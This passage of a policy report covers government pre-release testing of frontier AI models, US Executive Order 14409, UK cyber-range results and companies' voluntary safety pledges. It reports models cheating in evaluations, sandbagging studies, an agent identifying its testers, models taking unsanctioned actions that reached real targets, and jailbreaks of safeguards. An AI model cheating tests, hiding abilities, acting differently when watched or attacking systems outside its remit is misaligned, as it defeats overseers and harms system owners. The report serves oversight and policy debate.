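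The company announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right. Its misses made up 5.2% of the worrying prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so roughly three quarters of the test prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 2% or 3% could easily label all 80 correctly. That rate would matter a great deal in use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student or a curious reader. At 2%, the classifier would flag 200 of every 10,000 innocent conversations.

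When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A later step, in which another tool summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a good test of whether it works on live traffic, but the company gave no example of it catching a real would-be weapon maker.

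Even so, this may be the clearest case of a joint assessment that led to a working safeguard. The government had knowledge that nobody else could legally have, the company had the engineers and the users, and the remedy didn't delay any release. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The approach would be harder to copy for hacking, because plenty of people outside government know how to break into computers, and a request from someone repairing a system can look exactly like one from an attacker.

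### The CAISI testing agreements

CAISI's agreements cover more kinds of risk and more companies. On 29 August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would get access to major new models before and after public release, and would work with both companies on ways to measure and reduce risks (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with the British institute. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

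Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then, according to MeriTalk, CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not signed by 24 June, when the White House was urging it to.

The May announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the best public account of how the testing works. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from across the government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May, CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models.

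The first agreements, from 2024, were about safety, while the newer ones are also meant to inform the government about how America is doing in the international AI competition. CAISI's duties now include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the people who test the models also work for an office that defends the companies' interests abroad. That doesn't make the tests wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to see the results. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements contained no arrangement for telling the public about the tests.

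### How the British institute works

Britain started earlier, in June 2023, when Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised its government early or priority access to their models for safety research. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, covering both work with the institute and broader plans for using AI in Britain. In December 2025 the institute signed its own research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is voluntary, like all the earlier commitments.

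The institute has its own researchers and engineers and writes many of its own tests. In 2024 it publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to run them, so that companies and other governments can repeat a test under the same conditions. It keeps the sensitive test questions private. It doesn't certify any model as safe, partly because no set of tests could justify doing so, and it has no power to stop a release.

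In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They tested Claude's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, along with the strength of its safeguards, and published their findings after the model came out. Because the institutes used different tests, the developers got a second opinion for little extra effort.

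In the British institute's cyber tests of July 2026, models moved from the test environment to real targets. Its researchers still don't fully understand why, according to Nolan, and the institute is building new network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Britain could also lose the early access to American models on which its method depends if the new American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question.

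### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the American scheme. Some of the section's details are easy to misread.

A developer training a model that seems very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides whether the model passes the threshold. Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate",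 so a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners". News reports often wrongly describe this as access before public release, which can come months later. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 July and to the public on 1 September, the government's access could begin on 1 June, three months before the public launch. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. The developer and the government choose the remaining partners together.

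The 30 days apply only to models that already have the designation. Officials must therefore first determine whether a model is covered, using evidence such as a preliminary test or the developer's own data, and the order sets no time limit on that stage. It also doesn't specify what happens when the 30 days end. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit, so in principle the developer can then release the model. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues that the rules should explicitly make release the default when time runs out, and require any further restriction to rest on a named legal power with written reasons. Her example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which reached the public in July after a two-week restricted rollout, with no published rule on when the period began or what could extend it.

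The order gives developers little legal protection. It calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property safeguards, but under Section 5(c) it creates no right enforceable against the government. A company whose model leaked from a government computer would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, advises developers to study those terms carefully before opting in. It also expects foreign developers to hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency.

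The firm also notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered. Some secrecy makes sense, because a public list of hacking tests would help anyone training a model to hack, or to hide that it can hack. But De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption key length, with secret methods of assessment. The government could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. That seems a sensible compromise, though a hacking skill is harder to describe in public than the length of a key.

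### The framework that the public can't read

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, yet the White House chose not to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a staff-level briefing on 4 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

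Outsiders rely on accounts from people who were present or who spoke to someone who was. The right-hand column of this table draws on those accounts, as Nolan and Axios reported them.

| | The published order | The unpublished framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those with hacking ability above a classified threshold | Closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a national security risk, with no clear definition of either term |
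| Open models, whose weights anyone can download | No mention | Outside the scheme |
| When to submit | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | As close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who reviews | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Protection of the model | Terms on secrecy, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed logs, limits on employees' access |
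| Accidents with unreleased models | No mention | No process for reporting them to the public |

The limit on employees' access might be the most useful part. If it applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan reads it, a company would have to restrict its own use of a new model while the government examined it. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and most proposals for oversight begin only at release. The framework is weaker on accidents during that period. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in September that it lacks a reporting process. This matters because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The companies in the scheme were themselves working largely from memory of the text.

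Before most of this was known, the Congressional Research Service had named three ways the scheme could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The reported framework makes the second and third more likely. It excludes open models, including the strongest Chinese ones, and the order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would therefore not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. If companies submit models when they are nearly ready to launch, testers and developers have at most a month in total to find and fix a serious problem.

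The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the order supplies no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work out of existing budgets. It added that a government computer system holding details of the most capable models becomes an attractive target for spies.

### One agency as author and judge

In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on science policy, made a more basic criticism. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the NSA has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The order gives three departments the job of building the benchmark and requires the director to consult other officials, but those officials have no duty to run their own tests.

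The proposed remedy is to involve federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres do long-term research for a government sponsor and accept limits on outside work in return. They have secure facilities, cybersecurity experience and no income from AI developers. The Defense Department would designate some of them to check the assessments, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way.

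Such centres would be independent of the developers but less so of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, whose contracts support them. A centre that told the agency its benchmark was poor would be criticising part of its main customer. The plan would also take time, as the Federation concedes, and the window is only 30 days. Still, a second qualified group that could repeat the test in secret would be a real improvement, and the government would not have to publish anything sensitive.

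The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to the most capable models. About 100 organisations had this access by August, De Mooy reported, and nobody had published how they were chosen. Early access helps a bank to repair its systems, but it may also give the bank a lead over its competitors. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so that a rural hospital or a small water company could see whether it qualifies and apply.

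## What have joint assessments found, and how far can they be trusted?

Most of what the public knows about government tests of frontier AI comes from Britain, because UK AISI publishes many of its results and the American centre publishes few. The British tests of hacking ability are the longest series. In 2023 the institute's researchers mostly asked chatbots questions. Later they gave models puzzles that each involved breaking into a single system, and now they build simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, that a model has to take over from start to finish.

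### Simulated company networks

An early range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look round the network to full control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours to complete them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment.

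Neither range had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of the ranges, which the institute took as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved both ranges in May.

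| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Completed runs that ended in full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
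| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The institute needed a harder test, and spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy is a network with separate corporate, management and research areas, and its builders deliberately left no route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area without hints. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and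 $429 for GPT-6 Astra's median run.

A setup error made the test easier than UK AISI had intended. The models were meant to break into the network's outer computers first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services from the start, though without login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a hardened network, but weak evidence that they could get into one. The next version of the range will test both starting positions.

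Other conditions also helped the models. UK AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and one set of Windows defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

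The April result mainly changed the institute's own tests. Anthropic had already decided to limit Mythos Preview to a few partners, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 despite its score. Both Astra models already had public versions when the December result came out. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a level that includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing that ability, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports the rating that OpenAI eventually gave both models. The clearest effect was on defenders, as the NCSC told organisations to fix software flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

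### Chinese and American models

CAISI can test models with publicly downloadable weights without the developer's permission, and it has done so mainly with Chinese models. These tests are not joint risk assessments, because the developers take no part, but they make up much of what the centre has published.

In autumn 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model it had already tested. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subject areas. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed the model about eight months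 behind the leading American ones, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

The British institute, AISI, found a smaller gap when it tested hacking alone. In July, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Both governments may be right, since they tested different skills, but quoting any one figure as "China's lag" could mislead.

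CAISI (2026) and the British institute worked together on Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. They tested its hacking ability while Moonshot was preparing to release the weights. Kimi K3 did not achieve a full exploit, meaning complete control of a program through one of its flaws, in any of 41 tasks. The leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 did finish The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, and neither government had any power to stop it.

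Defenders can still use these comparisons to judge how much time they have. Haigh added the institute's estimate of the gap to the date of the Astra models and concluded that open models with similar hacking skills will probably arrive during 2027.

### Weak safeguards and how companies repaired them

A company can't easily remove a model's hacking skills without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Safeguards are easier to change, and government testers have had their most direct effect on products in this area.

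In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic gave the British and American testers early versions of its filters against dangerous requests. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses a model's safeguards for many different requests, and Anthropic redesigned the system instead of only blocking that one method.

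The British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems were in wide use. The report itself covers more than 30 systems. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did to jailbreak another released six months earlier. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that finds universal jailbreaks automatically, even in the best-defended systems, so expert effort may soon be a poor measure of security.

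Most accounts of the repairs come from the companies that made them. OpenAI says it retests new models against the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier ones, which is sensible because a repair to one model can disappear when the company trains the next. A government tester could check whether the repairs have lasted by repeating its old attacks, which would take fairly little work.

### What a clean test result can prove

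Testers run a model several times because it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose a model never takes over the network in ten runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The testers can therefore rule out a success rate above about 26% at 95% confidence. They can't rule out a rate of 20%, which would produce ten straight failures about one time in nine.

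| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 |

The costs are based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy and exclude staff time. For more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

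An attacker can also try more than once. At a 26% success rate, someone who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 3%, 23 attempts give about a 50% chance, and at $168 each they would cost less than $4,000. So a company that releases a model because it failed ten times has shown only that the model is unreliable at the task, which may not matter much to an attacker willing to keep trying.

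It would be better for the developer and the officials to agree beforehand on the highest success rate they could tolerate, and then do enough runs to rule out anything higher. For some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, that rate is probably too low to establish with any practical number of runs, so the decision has to depend on safeguards and on who gets the model.

Successes are far more informative, because a single one is enough to prove that a model can do a task. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78% at the same confidence level.

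Small samples also make rankings uncertain. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in one of ten. If the two models were equally capable and had four successes between them, Kimi K3 would have one or none about 29% of the time by chance. The result on the 41 exploit tasks is much stronger evidence that American models were ahead. Partial scores also help, because a model that usually completes 22 of 32 steps is closer to success than one that usually stops at the fifth.

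All of this arithmetic deals only with luck. Repeating the test a thousand times would not have corrected the router in Zero Energy.

### Why results may not hold outside the test

Models usually perform better when testers let them use more tokens (short chunks of text). In April, UK AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The institute's February estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing allowed models only 2.5 million. That estimate put the doubling time at 4.7 months, down from eight months in the November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute has since found that raising the token cap changes how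 fast frontier models appear to improve.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, drew on these estimates when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports. The upward trend is hardly in doubt, but a minister planning around an exact doubling time should know how much it depends on a spending limit that the testers chose. UK AISI treats its Zero Energy results as a minimum because an outside group with a bigger budget, better tools or a skilled human guiding the model could do better.

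Models may also act differently when tested. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model seem more skilled than it is. A model could also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In a study published in December 2025, one team at the institute secretly trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them.

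A model can behave differently under test only if it recognises the test. In April 2026 researchers put an AI agent in a closed environment on the institute's systems, and it worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite their countermeasures. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. The problem probably matters less for tests of hacking skill, where the model has been told to try its best, than for tests of whether it behaves well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, was more reassuring, telling NPR in September that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

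Accidents have sometimes revealed behaviour that planned tests missed. In the British tests that went wrong in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 separate unsanctioned actions, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no real-world harm. Within two months it had built a simulation to look for such behaviour, and found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

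Outside testers often have very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. The standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Testers can save time by running many copies at once, but they can't build a new test that quickly. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, so even the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows would help only if the right test already existed.

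A model also differs from the product or organisation that uses it. A product adds filters, monitoring and connections to other software, and several agents may work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each of these adds variation to the results, and called the state of the field "a mess." The government's tests usually isolate the model by removing its safeguards, so the results are of little use for judging what an ordinary customer could do with it.

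British officials accept this limit. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by the NCSC and DSIT, the institute's parent department, says tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of the real world. The government has also been exploring how frontier models perform in its own cyber defence. Some sceptics go further, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines this argument. It is a fair reason not to treat a benchmark as a forecast, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards when customers used it, and criminals need time to adopt new tools. According to ITPro, by November the NCSC was receiving more reports of AI-assisted attacks in one month than in the previous six combined.

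### What secrecy costs

Testers have good reasons to keep their questions and methods secret, but publishing a test's success rates, costs and conditions reveals much less. UK AISI published all three for Zero Energy, including its own mistake. Without the conditions, a reader would have taken the 12 out of 12 success rate as proof that the models could break in from outside.

CAISI has reportedly had orders since June to stop publishing its assessments. The evaluations of named models that it has released since it was renamed in 2025 are mostly of Chinese models. An American hospital choosing an AI supplier can therefore read a government account of DeepSeek's weaknesses, but will find much less about the American models it is more likely to buy. Companies fill some of the gap with system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models, but these often give few details of how the testers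 got their results. Conrad Stosz of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

The public also can't tell whether the testing works. Secrecy hides any serious weakness that CAISI found and the company fixed, a success that would help justify the centre's budget. It also protects any company that released a model without fixing such a weakness. A few months after each release, the centre could publish which risks it tested, how many runs it did, whether the model crossed a threshold and what the developer changed, while keeping every test question classified.

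## Do companies keep safety promises that no law enforces?

A developer usually makes the final decision on releasing a model, so its public promises may be one of the few limits on what it releases. Since 2023, the big AI companies have made safety promises to two American presidents, at an international summit and in their own policies.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July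 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

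On average, the companies had public evidence for 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple got 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between kinds of promise.

| Promise from 2023 | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
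| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the list | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

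Companies mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep or help sell the product. Every company describes what its model can do, because customers want to know. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%.) The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%.

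The scores could be too harsh, because a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. But at least one company publicly met each of the security items, so some disclosure is possible. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

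The study can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House commitments partly described what those companies were already doing.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

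At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies, including three from China, signed a more ambitious set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. They also said they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) traces the idea to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

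Eighteen months later, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, including all three from China, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Compliance was poor given that the promise required only a document.

The 12 published frameworks vary a lot in quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve theirs a great deal without devising new practices.

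These numbers measure how much the companies commit to in their documents, and a careful company could have a vague framework. But a vague promise is hard to break. Most frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure their risk against what competitors do, which could let the industry lower its standards together. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

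California's SB 53 gives this wording legal weight, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a company breaking its own framework. It would be hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a third version that left out the pause.

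Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new level, because doing so would trigger very costly measures.

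*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists other losses besides the pause. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, but this is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold for automated research applies only when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

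In return, Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, and to publish a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals too, but describes them as "not hard commitments".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic or for labs and governments to coordinate, but he credits the company for announcing the change in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably.

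Anthropic broadened its escape clause between versions. Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but later changed their minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company won't keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in exchange.

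This defence is reasonable, but it gives little reason to rely on voluntary promises. Anthropic concedes in the document that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected to be put at a disadvantage by keeping it, before that had happened.

Anthropic has done better with softer goals. In February it set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic assessed this itself, and it compared its own efforts with the scheme's only on the biological weapons filters.

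On 30 November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So a company may pause without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic can stop it from ending the pause whenever it likes.

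### Other companies' retreat

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded nine companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, using public information and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got an A in any area. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven experts did the grading and that Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the survey. Mistral, which releases its models for anyone to download, said the method didn't suit its approach.

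The grades depend on how the reviewers weigh very different things, and an A to F scale is a poor guide to any one promise. More usefully, the reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated their commitments to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. All four had promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't control its risks, but the Seoul commitments include no penalty for breaking that promise.

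Companies have dropped other kinds of promise too. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military use of their models.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year to counter commercial pressure with reputational pressure. Bad publicity may well push companies to publish more, but it evidently wasn't enough to make them keep their pause commitments, which would have cost them most.

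### The Accord of September 2026

The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023 and at Seoul, were not among them. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
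2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The Accord fills some gaps in the earlier promises. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had no role for internal audit, and the 2023 commitments had no way to check whether anyone kept them. The Accord itself had no dates at first. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on five dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

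| Deadline | What each company agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
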